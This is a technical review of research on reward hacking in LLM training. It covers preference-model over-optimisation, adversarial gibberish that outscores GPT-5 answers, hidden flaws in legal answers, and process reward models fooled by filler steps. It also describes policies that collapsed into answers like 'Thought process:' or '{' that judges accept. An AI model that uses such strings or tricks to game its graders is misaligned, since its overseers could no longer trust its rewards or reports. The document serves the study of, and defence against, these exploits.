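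A verifier that wrongly accepts a worthless answer gives it the same reward as a correct one, but a preference model can score it above every honest answer. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes seven good answers and one piece of gibberish. If a verifier accepts all eight, the policy learns nothing from them. If a preference model scores the good answers at 17 and the gibberish at 33, training makes the gibberish more likely and the good answers less likely. Verifier mistakes do the most damage on problems the policy can't solve, while preference model mistakes can do damage on any prompt.

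A preference model's mistakes can also be harmless. If it scores gibberish far too high but still below honest answers, training continues to favour the honest answers.

### Over-optimisation

Long before the attacks on verifiers, researchers noticed that training too hard against a preference model eventually makes the policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human annotators would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model (the proxy) and scored the results with the gold model.

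The experiments optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

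best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets how soon the gain turns into a loss. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed to hold at n = 60,000.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small drop in β can raise the peak gold score substantially. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a divergence of about 7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak by about a third, to 1.79, at a divergence of about 20.

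More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy had little effect on where the gold score peaked. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which developers often add to prevent over-optimisation, worked no better than stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

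Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data, where the pairwise loss provides no correction. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also warn that their policies couldn't deliberately manipulate the proxy, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can. Because the gold model was itself a reward model, the experiment couldn't capture the mistakes people make when comparing answers.

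### What later work changed

The reinforcement learning formula also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a separate reward model, probably because the preference pairs are incomplete in the same ways.

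Another common remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round of retraining brings a smaller gain. Gao and colleagues had derived a similar result from their formula. If the policy covers the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

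The 2022 experiments gave no clear formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy can't reliably do better than picking the best of them. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n answers is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3.7 for a thousand answers and 5.3 for a million, so a thousand times more data raises it by only about 40%. Letting the policy move much further than log M brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

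Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The formula limits how much a policy can gain but not how much harm a flawed reward model can do. Its derivation assumes that answers appearing in no comparison are of average quality, though gibberish is much worse.

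### High scores for gibberish

The gap in the pairwise loss suggests that some strange text should receive very high scores. In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for such text on two open preference models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One, built on Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of reward models, and the other, built on Qwen3-8B, ranked sixth. For each reward model, they trained a policy with the model's score as the only feedback. They also changed how the policy connected to the reward model, so that its output no longer had to arrive as readable text.

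They then sampled eight responses from each trained policy to each of 100 new prompts and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers and random tokens.

| Reward model | Answers by GPT-5 | Random tokens | Trained gibberish | Gibberish that beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B version | 8.1 | −7.9 | 16.9 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B version | 17.5 | −3.4 | 33.6 | 98% |

Both models scored the trained gibberish far above GPT-5's answers but gave random tokens low scores. They extrapolate sensibly to most strange text, but a policy trained to raise the score can find the exceptions.

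Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the gibberish scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5 on the Llama version, but this ratio has no real meaning, because adding 100 to every score would bring it close to one without changing the reward model's preferences. The differences between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even the smaller lead, 8.7 points on the Qwen version, corresponds to odds of about 6,000 to 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish.

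The gibberish outscored GPT-5 by a wider margin on the Llama version, 16.2 points. That version's scores are also more spread out, but its margin is still larger as a share of the distance between the scores for random tokens and GPT-5, at 77% compared with 54% on the Qwen version. A better benchmark rank therefore didn't come with more resistance. The attacking policies also differed, so the reward models may not be the only reason for the gap.

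The two models also gave high scores to different text. For the Qwen version, high-scoring text consisted of repeated fragments of several languages and computer code. For the Llama version, it was mostly reserved tokens, placeholders in the model's vocabulary that almost never appear in ordinary text. Human comparisons would rarely include these tokens, so the pairwise loss would barely constrain their scores.

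Zhang and colleagues don't report whether gibberish found on one model also fools the other. It might not, since the two sets of gibberish differ in content and Llama's reserved tokens don't exist as such in Qwen's vocabulary. A second attack on the Qwen version, using a different policy and a different conversion between the vocabularies, produced different gibberish that beat GPT-5 93% of the time. A single reward model can thus have more than one weakness of this kind, and blocking one set of strings may leave others open.

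A policy in ordinary training is less likely to find this gibberish, because its output reaches the reward model as text, and many of these token sequences are hard or impossible to produce that way. The high scores also depended on length. When Zhang and colleagues cut off the last eighth of the gibberish, the Llama version's score fell from over 30 to about 7, well below GPT-5's average. A policy that moved towards shorter versions would therefore get a lower reward than it did with sensible answers. The study shows that the weaknesses exist, but not how often they would affect a normal training run.

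### Flaws in readable answers

A policy is much more likely to produce readable answers with hidden flaws. *HARVE* introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one specific flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing general-purpose benchmark.

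The flaws fall into five categories:

- fake or unsupported authority,
- broken reasoning, such as a missing step or a reversed burden of proof,
- flattery, including the removal of necessary caveats,
- answers to a related but different question, and
- polished writing that hides a mistake.

The table shows how often each of eight open reward models scored the good answer higher on the 967 pairs reserved for testing. Random guessing would give 50%.

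| Reward model | Fake authority | Broken reasoning | Flattery | Off topic | Polish | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 56.6 | 73.6 | 82.9 | 52.2 | 75.6 | 67.5 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 89.9 | 66.4 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 79.3 | 70.0 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 55.1 | 83.6 | 64.8 | 88.9 | 79.8 | 74.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 78.3 | 89.3 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
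| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 81.3 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 53.5 | 75.6 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 72.2 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 83.8 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 66.8 | 88.1 | 79.9 |

A reward model that resists one kind of flaw may do very poorly on another. GRM-Llama-3.2 recognised most off-topic answers but did little better than chance on fake authority, while the 1.8B InternLM2 model had the opposite problem. Results on some individual types of flaw were even worse than these averages. When a hacked answer merely left out the good answer's caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the good answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs. Training a policy on its scores would strongly favour answers that sound more certain than they should.

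Size is a poor predictor of robustness among these eight models. The larger InternLM2 model did better than the smaller one, but two Skywork models with 3B and 8B parameters beat both. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models resist over-optimisation better (Zhang and colleagues cite this work as finding the opposite), but the proxy models Gao and colleagues tested shared an architecture and training data, while the eight models here differ in both.

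Two comparisons suggest that training matters more than the base model. GRM-Llama-3.2 and Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 are the same size and share a base model family, yet their results differ by more than ten percentage points on eight of the benchmark's 13 detailed types of flaw. RM-Mistral and FsfairX-LLaMA3 have different base models but come from overlapping groups of researchers, who may have trained them in similar ways. Their results differ by at most ten points on 12 of the 13 types. These are only two pairs, chosen after seeing the results, so a controlled comparison is still needed.

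In the legal part of the benchmark, GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked answers, while attorneys wrote or edited the good ones. Reward models that favor typical LLM style could therefore score a hacked answer higher partly because of its wording, not only because they missed the flaw.

### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* also proposes a repair that requires no further training. A reward model of this kind computes a hidden state h from the prompt and answer, and its last layer, the reward head, multiplies h by a list of weights w to get the score:

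r = w · h

The repair starts with pairs in which the reward model preferred the hacked answer. For each type of flaw, it takes the average change in the hidden state from the good answer to the hacked one. This gives a direction v along which the model's score rises when it should fall. The method then subtracts the part of w that points along these directions:

w_new = w − αPw

P is the projection onto the directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. This α is unrelated to the one in the over-optimisation formulas.

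In a simple example, the hidden state has two numbers and the head has weights (1, 1). A good answer has the state (3, 1) and scores 4, while the hacked version has the state (2, 3) and scores 5. The change from good to hacked is (−1, 2). With α = 1, the new weights are (1.2, 0.6) and both answers score 4.2. With α = 1.25, the weights are (1.25, 0.5), and the good answer scores 4.25 while the hacked version scores 4.

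Setting α = 1 removes the whole component along v, so movement along v no longer changes the score and the average fooled pair ends in a tie. The good answer in such a pair scores higher only when α is above 1. The selected values for the eight models range from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edit both removes a bad preference and adds a mild penalty for whatever distinguishes the hacked answers.

For each reward model, the edit targeted the three or four types of legal flaw it handled worst. The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which the good answer won. "Fine-tuning" refers to the better of two versions trained on a mix of general preference data and RewardHackBench pairs.

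| Reward model | Targeted: original | Targeted: fine-tuned | Targeted: edited | Other: original | Other: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 53.2 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 58.9 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 46.5 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 75.1 | 76.9 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 67.9 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
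| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 57.5 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 65.9 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 73.2 | 75.4 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

The edit improved every model on the targeted flaws, by 24 points on average, and beat fine-tuning by about 17 points. The paper's text gives smaller averages, 21.1 and 13.7 points, which don't match its table. Results on the other flaws changed little. According to the text, they improved for all eight models, but three got slightly worse.

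The researchers also tested the edited models on the hard part of RM-Bench, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Seven of the eight improved, and RM-Mistral rose from 44.4% to 65.1%. However, the researchers took RM-Bench results into account when they chose α, which weakens the evidence of a general benefit. Some models also scored lower in particular subjects. GRM-Llama-3.2, for instance, fell from 36.2% to 28.9% in mathematics.

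The edit does more than cancel a preference for polished writing. In a separate experiment, removing a general "style" direction lowered results on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised them by 16.7.

Nobody has yet trained a policy against an edited reward model. The edit covers only a few directions, identified from known flaws, and a policy could learn to exploit others. The edit might well not affect the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, because that gibberish differs from a good answer in ways that no legal example would reveal. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states and weights, so outside developers can't apply it to a closed model. Developers more commonly use adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the reward model's training data.

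### From a yes/no judge to a five-point scale

The studies above attacked preference models directly. Li and colleagues instead tested whether strings that fool a yes/no judge also raise the scores of a model that gives ratings. They found strings that fooled Llama-3.2-3B as a yes/no judge and inserted them into answers graded by LMUnit, a 70B model built on Llama 3.1 that rates answers from 1 to 5. The answers were the rejected ones from preference pairs in RewardBench, an older benchmark, so most should have received low ratings.

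LMUnit rated 37.7% of the rejected answers 4 or higher without any string, and a reported 80.9% with the strings. The average rating rose from 2.68 to 4.16. The most effective strings combined Llama's chat markers with an explicit "yes", so text that suggests a verdict seems to raise ratings even when the judge has to give a number.

Li and colleagues calculated the 80.9% by taking the highest rate that any string reached at each of six lengths and averaging those six rates, which ranged from 64.5% to 100%. Because they chose the best strings after seeing the results, the 80.9% overstates how well a typical string works. The 37.7% doesn't involve this kind of selection.

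A more serious problem is that the reported rates don't fit the stated sample size. Li and colleagues state that they used 100 rejected answers, but a share of 100 answers must be a whole percentage, and the rate without strings is 37.7%. That rate does match 20 of 53 answers. At every length, the rate with strings also equals 20 divided by the number of strings tested. For example, they tested 27 strings at one length and reported a rate of 74.1%, which is 20 divided by 27. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the rates measured shares of answers. The strings may well raise LMUnit's ratings, but the size of the effect is uncertain until someone repeats the test.

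Even a correct figure would be weak evidence about preference reward models in general. LMUnit rates answers on a fixed scale, so a string can't push an answer above the top rating, whereas an ordinary pairwise model's score has no upper limit. Both models in this test also belong to the Llama family and share many chat markers. A more informative test would submit the same strings to pairwise models from several families, such as the eight in RewardHackBench.

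### Can preference models and verifiers be ranked?

Master-RM accepted 0.1% of worthless answers in the test by Zhao and colleagues, and the best preference model in RewardHackBench chose the hacked answer, or gave a tie, in 16% of pairs. These rates aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. Master-RM was given the correct answer and had to reject blanks and stock phrases, while the preference model had no reference and had to detect when a full-length legal answer lacked a caveat or cited a false authority.

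Testing a verifier and a preference model on the same answers would only partly solve the problem of comparing them, because a verifier is fooled when it gives a wrong verdict, while a preference model is fooled when it scores a worse answer above a better one. One could convert the verifier's verdicts into comparisons by pairing each worthless answer with a correct one, but the result would depend on how ties are counted. If a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of worthless ones, and its errors are independent, it is fooled in 0.5% of pairs when ties don't count as failures and 14.5% when they do.

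| Outcome for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct answer accepted | 85.5% |
| Same verdict for both | 14.0% |
| Only the worthless answer accepted | 0.5% |

RewardHackBench counts ties as failures, so this verifier would fail on 14.5% of pairs and do worse than a preference model that fails on 10%. If only outright wins for the worthless answer counted as failures, the verifier would fail on 0.5% of pairs, one-twentieth of the preference model's rate. Neither rule is clearly right. A tie between two accepted answers does not train the policy to prefer the worthless one, but the verifier still rewards the worthless answer more than any answer it rejects.

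An on-policy test avoids the conversion by measuring both judges on the same scale. Researchers could train copies of one policy against a verifier and against a preference model on the same maths problems, then use a hidden rule-based checker, as Lyu and colleagues did, to measure how many problems each copy really solves. But this comparison is possible only where answers can be checked, and there a developer would normally choose a verifier anyway. Advice and creative writing have no reference answer for a verifier to use, so the practical choice is among preference models and judges that assess the reasoning step by step.

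## Reward models that score each reasoning step

Like other reward models, a process reward model usually has no reference answer, but developers train it to grade each step of a solution instead of comparing whole answers. This should make it harder to fool, because a polished conclusion doesn't change the low score the model already gave to a faulty step. How well this works depends on where the step labels come from and how developers combine the step scores into one reward.

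### Where the step labels come from

At the end of each step, the model outputs a number p between 0 and 1. If the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, the usual loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Unlike a preference model's pairwise loss, this loss pushes each score towards a fixed value, but neither loss directly corrects the scores of text that resembles nothing in the training data.

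Some labels come from people who mark each step of a solution, as in the public dataset PRM800K. This is expensive, so many developers instead have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations per step. If two of the eight succeed, the step's "soft" label is 0.25, while its "hard" label is positive because at least one continuation succeeded.

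Sampled continuations measure how likely a model is to reach the right answer from a given step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. A strong model may recover from an earlier mistake, and a weak one may fail after a correct step. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7B maths model on labels from different sources and tested each version on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions.

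| Source of the step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| An LLM grading each step | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 |

The released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained only on solutions where the sampled continuations and an LLM agreed on the location of the first error. It scored 73.5, compared with 42.1 and 36.4 for the 7B and 1.5B Skywork models. On solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, the Qwen model found the error 53.9% of the time, while the Skywork models found it less than 28% of the time.

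### From step scores to one reward

Suppose a policy answers the perpendicular line problem in four steps, but in the third it writes the direction as (8, 2, 1) instead of (8, 2, −1). A judge gives the steps the invented scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.60. The solution gets 0.10 if the reward is the minimum score, but 0.60 if it is the last step's score, even though the judge scored the incorrect step low.

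The table adds three more rules and two manipulations. In the first manipulation, the policy appends four filler steps that each score 0.95. In the second, it replaces the solution with a single harmless opening sentence that also scores 0.95.

| Rule | Original solution | With filler | Opening sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
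| Average | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 2.55 | 6.35 | 0.95 |

Adding filler to a solution can't raise the minimum or the product of its step scores, but both rules reward a policy for writing less. Under the product, even a correct solution scores low if it is long, since twenty steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.36. Summing the step scores rewards longer solutions.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using the minimum or product of the step scores when a reward model was trained on labels from people or an LLM. For models trained on labels from sampled continuations, the last step's score is more suitable because those labels already depend on the final answer. It also selected better answers in their tests.

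In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) compared two rules for combining step scores, the average and the minimum, on the same reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They took 107 correct solutions to school arithmetic problems, made the final answers wrong and searched for edits that still raised the score. They found 44 such edits when the score was the average, the largest of which raised it by 0.294, and one when it was the minimum. All the successful edits added filler, and filler with no content worked just as well in a control experiment.

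If a solution has k steps with average score r and the policy appends m steps with average score u, the average changes by

m / (k + m) × (u − r)

so any filler that scores above the solution's own average helps. Most of the gains were small, and only 3.7% of problems had an edit that raised the average by more than 0.1. On harder problems from MATH-500, the minimum rule allowed 19 successful edits against 41 for the average, but none raised the score by more than about 0.02.

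### Eight kinds of edit

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues tested the two Skywork models and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B under increasing pressure, first with fixed edits, then with an adversarial search, and then with training. They used the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen.

For the fixed edits, GPT-4o rewrote ProcessBench solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four of the edits keep the meaning, so the score should stay the same, and the other four damage the reasoning or its link to the question. GPT-4o checked the results, and the researchers also inspected cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7B models.

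| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| *Meaning kept* | | |
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Meaning damaged* | | |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

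Rewording solutions or changing their length moved the vast majority of scores by less than 0.1. A false assumption usually lowered Qwen's score heavily, although many solutions containing one kept their high scores. Damaged reasoning hardly changed Skywork's scores on average. Some of the drops may be small because many ProcessBench solutions contain errors to begin with, and a score already near zero can't fall much further.

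The paper leaves unclear which model better detects an unrelated question. According to its text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly fails to detect it. But in the table, Qwen has the larger average drop. Skywork's reported average and spread also imply that at most about 15% of its scores fell by 0.8 or more, so "reliably" is too strong.

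Tiwari and colleagues had presented this part of the work at a 2025 workshop as PRMProbe. That study also applied eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions. Superficial edits had little effect, but a substantial share of corrupted solutions kept their scores. PRMProbe is an earlier stage of the same project, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. *PRMBench* (Song et al., 2025) offers some independent support. It tested 25 process reward models and prompted LLMs on 6,216 problems and found significant weaknesses in their ability to detect errors.

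### Searching for text that raises the score

Tiwari and colleagues used each judge's gradients to find up to 100 tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They ran this adversarial search on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then inserted the same tokens into eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The table gives average scores without and with 100 added tokens.

| Judge | AIME 2024 (search) | AIME 2025 (transfer) |
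|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

With the added text, the small Skywork model gave flawed solutions almost full marks, and the text worked equally well on problems not used in the search. Much of it was mathematical connecting words and formatting, which a policy could easily write. The larger Skywork model was much less affected. Size may well have helped, since both models come from the same developer, but eight solutions is a very small sample.

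Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to the minimum rule, under which raising one step's score doesn't help if another stays low. The arithmetic supports this, but the search on Qwen ended with a lower score than it started with, so the attack may have failed because the search was poor. The two attacks are also hard to compare because the tokens had to be placed before the solution for Qwen and after it for Skywork.

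### Training a policy on the scores

In the last experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using the process reward model's score as the only reward.

With Skywork 1.5B as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of problems solved never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. With Qwen 7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with a single sentence saying that it would work step by step. When every answer in a group is that sentence, all of them receive the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from.

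Qwen 7B had resisted the search completely but failed faster in training. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, so the lowest-scoring step still kept the overall score low. In training, the policy could avoid that step by leaving out the solution altogether.

The evidence of manipulation is that the reward rose so much without a matching improvement in accuracy. The low accuracy alone is weaker evidence. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3% to 4% is about one problem. A model this small can solve almost none of them before training, so the policy had hardly any correct solutions to learn from.

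Tiwari and colleagues tested what Skywork had rewarded by rewording the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, but fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. They attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. This figure applies only to the 1.5B Skywork model. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since rewording would also preserve mistakes that the judge overlooks.

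Rewording had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions in the test with fixed edits, although that test used the larger Skywork model. A reward model's scores may therefore seem insensitive to style until a policy has trained against it and found the particular phrasing that raises them.

### Do these models reward fluent text?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. The rewording experiment and the effect of connecting words in the search both support this for Skywork 1.5B.

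Fluency is a poor explanation for Qwen 7B's scores. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet it lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 on average. The policy trained on Qwen earned high scores with a single sentence that was not especially well written. The sentence contained no mathematical error, so a judge that looks for errors would not mark it down.

Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, which may also explain why it reacts weakly to false assumptions. In the paper's example, the calculation continues as before without using the added assumption, so the assumption might not lower the solution's chance of success much.

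Other evidence challenges the finding that superficial edits hardly matter. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of answer-preserving edits on 4,687 solutions, many of them deliberately corrupted. The table shows how often the score rose by more than 10% of its original value.

| Judge | Redundant steps added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
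| Math-Shepherd 7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow 8B | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

Redundant steps affected Qwen more than any other model, although extra words had hardly changed its score in the other study. The rule for combining step scores probably explains much of this difference, because Shihab and colleagues' analysis assumes an average, which filler can raise, while Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum. The 10% threshold also counts tiny changes, such as a rise from 0.050 to 0.056.

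RLHFlow's rates are low, but its scores were a poor measure of correctness before any edit, with a correlation of only 0.10. The Skywork row is uncertain because Shihab and colleagues list an 8B model, while the other studies list only 1.5B and 7B versions.

### When training on step scores helps

A policy trained on a process reward model can improve before it starts exploiting the model's errors. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train policies on about 8,000 competition problems, many of which the policies could already solve. With step scores as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3, compared with 48.3 after training on checked final answers. Both post-training scores come from the best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

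Whether training stayed stable depended on how it credited each reasoning step. The standard method credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Steps that only discussed the problem scored well, so the policy learned to discuss problems without solving them. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the benchmark average had fallen to about 30. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the lowest score in the solution to every reasoning step up to and including the one that received it, and gave later steps no credit. This kept training stable for more than 200 training steps.

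The policy still began to exploit the judge around training step 270, by producing irrelevant pleasantries or nothing at all. This closely resembles what happened with Qwen 7B in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. The two judges had different training data, but both experiments scored each reasoning step for correctness and let the worst one determine the reward. The shared design is therefore a more likely cause than a quirk of either model.

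### What scoring by steps adds to the weakness

A reward model trained to label steps learns whether each step is acceptable given what came before, but a solution also has to reach an answer. An empty or purely introductory response has no bad steps, so it gets full marks under the minimum rule, which scores a response by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows.

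Scoring each step also lets the policy raise its reward by changing how many steps it writes. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that weighted the average step score at 40% and the overall verdict at 60% led the policy to write more and more steps. Another method, without a penalty on steps, led the policy to put everything into a single step.

The training labels affect which of these exploits appears. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a supervised judge collapsed into empty or very short answers after about 30 iterations. With a judge trained without supervision, exploitation began much later. A variant of the unsupervised judge made by supervised fine-tuning also avoided the empty answers, which suggests that fine-tuning alone didn't cause them. But the policy found another exploit, writing its whole solution as a single long step.

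Checking some final answers partly makes up for the weaknesses of step scores. When Cheng and colleagues added reference answers for a tenth of their problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably and averaged 53.3 across benchmarks, higher than with step scores or answer checks alone.

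## Which weaknesses a model in training comes to exploit

The policies trained on step scores learned to write empty answers or a single opening sentence without being shown either exploit. A policy can exploit a weakness only if it happens to write text that triggers it, and tests with fixed strings don't measure how often a policy writes such text.

### A collapse into two words

Zhao and colleagues began testing trivial strings after a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as its KL divergence from its starting point rose sharply.

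After training, the policy answered 94.3% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:" and another 3.0% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the policy's empty answers as correct.

Testing this judge with fixed strings would have shown that it was unsafe, but not which phrase the policy would end up using. In the later replacement test, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 79% of the time, "Solution" 82% and the Chinese word for "solution" 80%, averaged over the test's five datasets. Yet neither "Solution" nor the Chinese word appears in the published list of the trained policy's answers, which covers 99% of them.

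The likely reason is that the policy already began more of its answers with "Thought process:". In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues prompted the model to solve the problem and "give your thought process". If the training prompt had similar wording, the phrase would have been a natural way to start an answer. Checking this would require counting how often the policy wrote each phrase before training.

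### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues made this kind of count in a controlled experiment and combined it with the judge's acceptance rate:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of answers the policy writes in each training step (256 in their runs), p is the share of answers that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those answers. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

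Suppose a policy answers with a lone "{" 2% of the time. R1-Distill-Verifier accepts "{" on 63% of problems, so the exposure, or the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.63, about 3.2. Its base model accepts "{" on only 13% of problems, for an exposure of about 0.7. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, so the policy would probably come to exploit "{" when trained against R1-Distill-Verifier but not when trained against the base model.

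The same formula explains why a seriously flawed judge can be harmless for a particular policy. The starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote worthless answers of the known types so rarely that its exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them. When Lyu and colleagues trained this unmodified policy against R1-Distill-Verifier, it produced five such answers in 76,800 and did not exploit the verifier.

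### Auditing the judges and seeding the policy

The experiment began with an audit of seven judges. Each judge graded 14 strings, one for each known type of worthless answer, on 471 maths problems. The table shows some of the results and each judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accuracy | Worthless answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 97.9% | "{" 63%, "Thought process:" 61% |
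| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | "{" 13%, "Thought process:" 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 96.7% | empty explanation 90%, claim of authority 61%, fake system notice 30% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | no string above 0.4% |
| General-Verifier | 98.8% | at least one string at roughly 10% or more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.7% | "Thought process:" 86%, "{" 69% |
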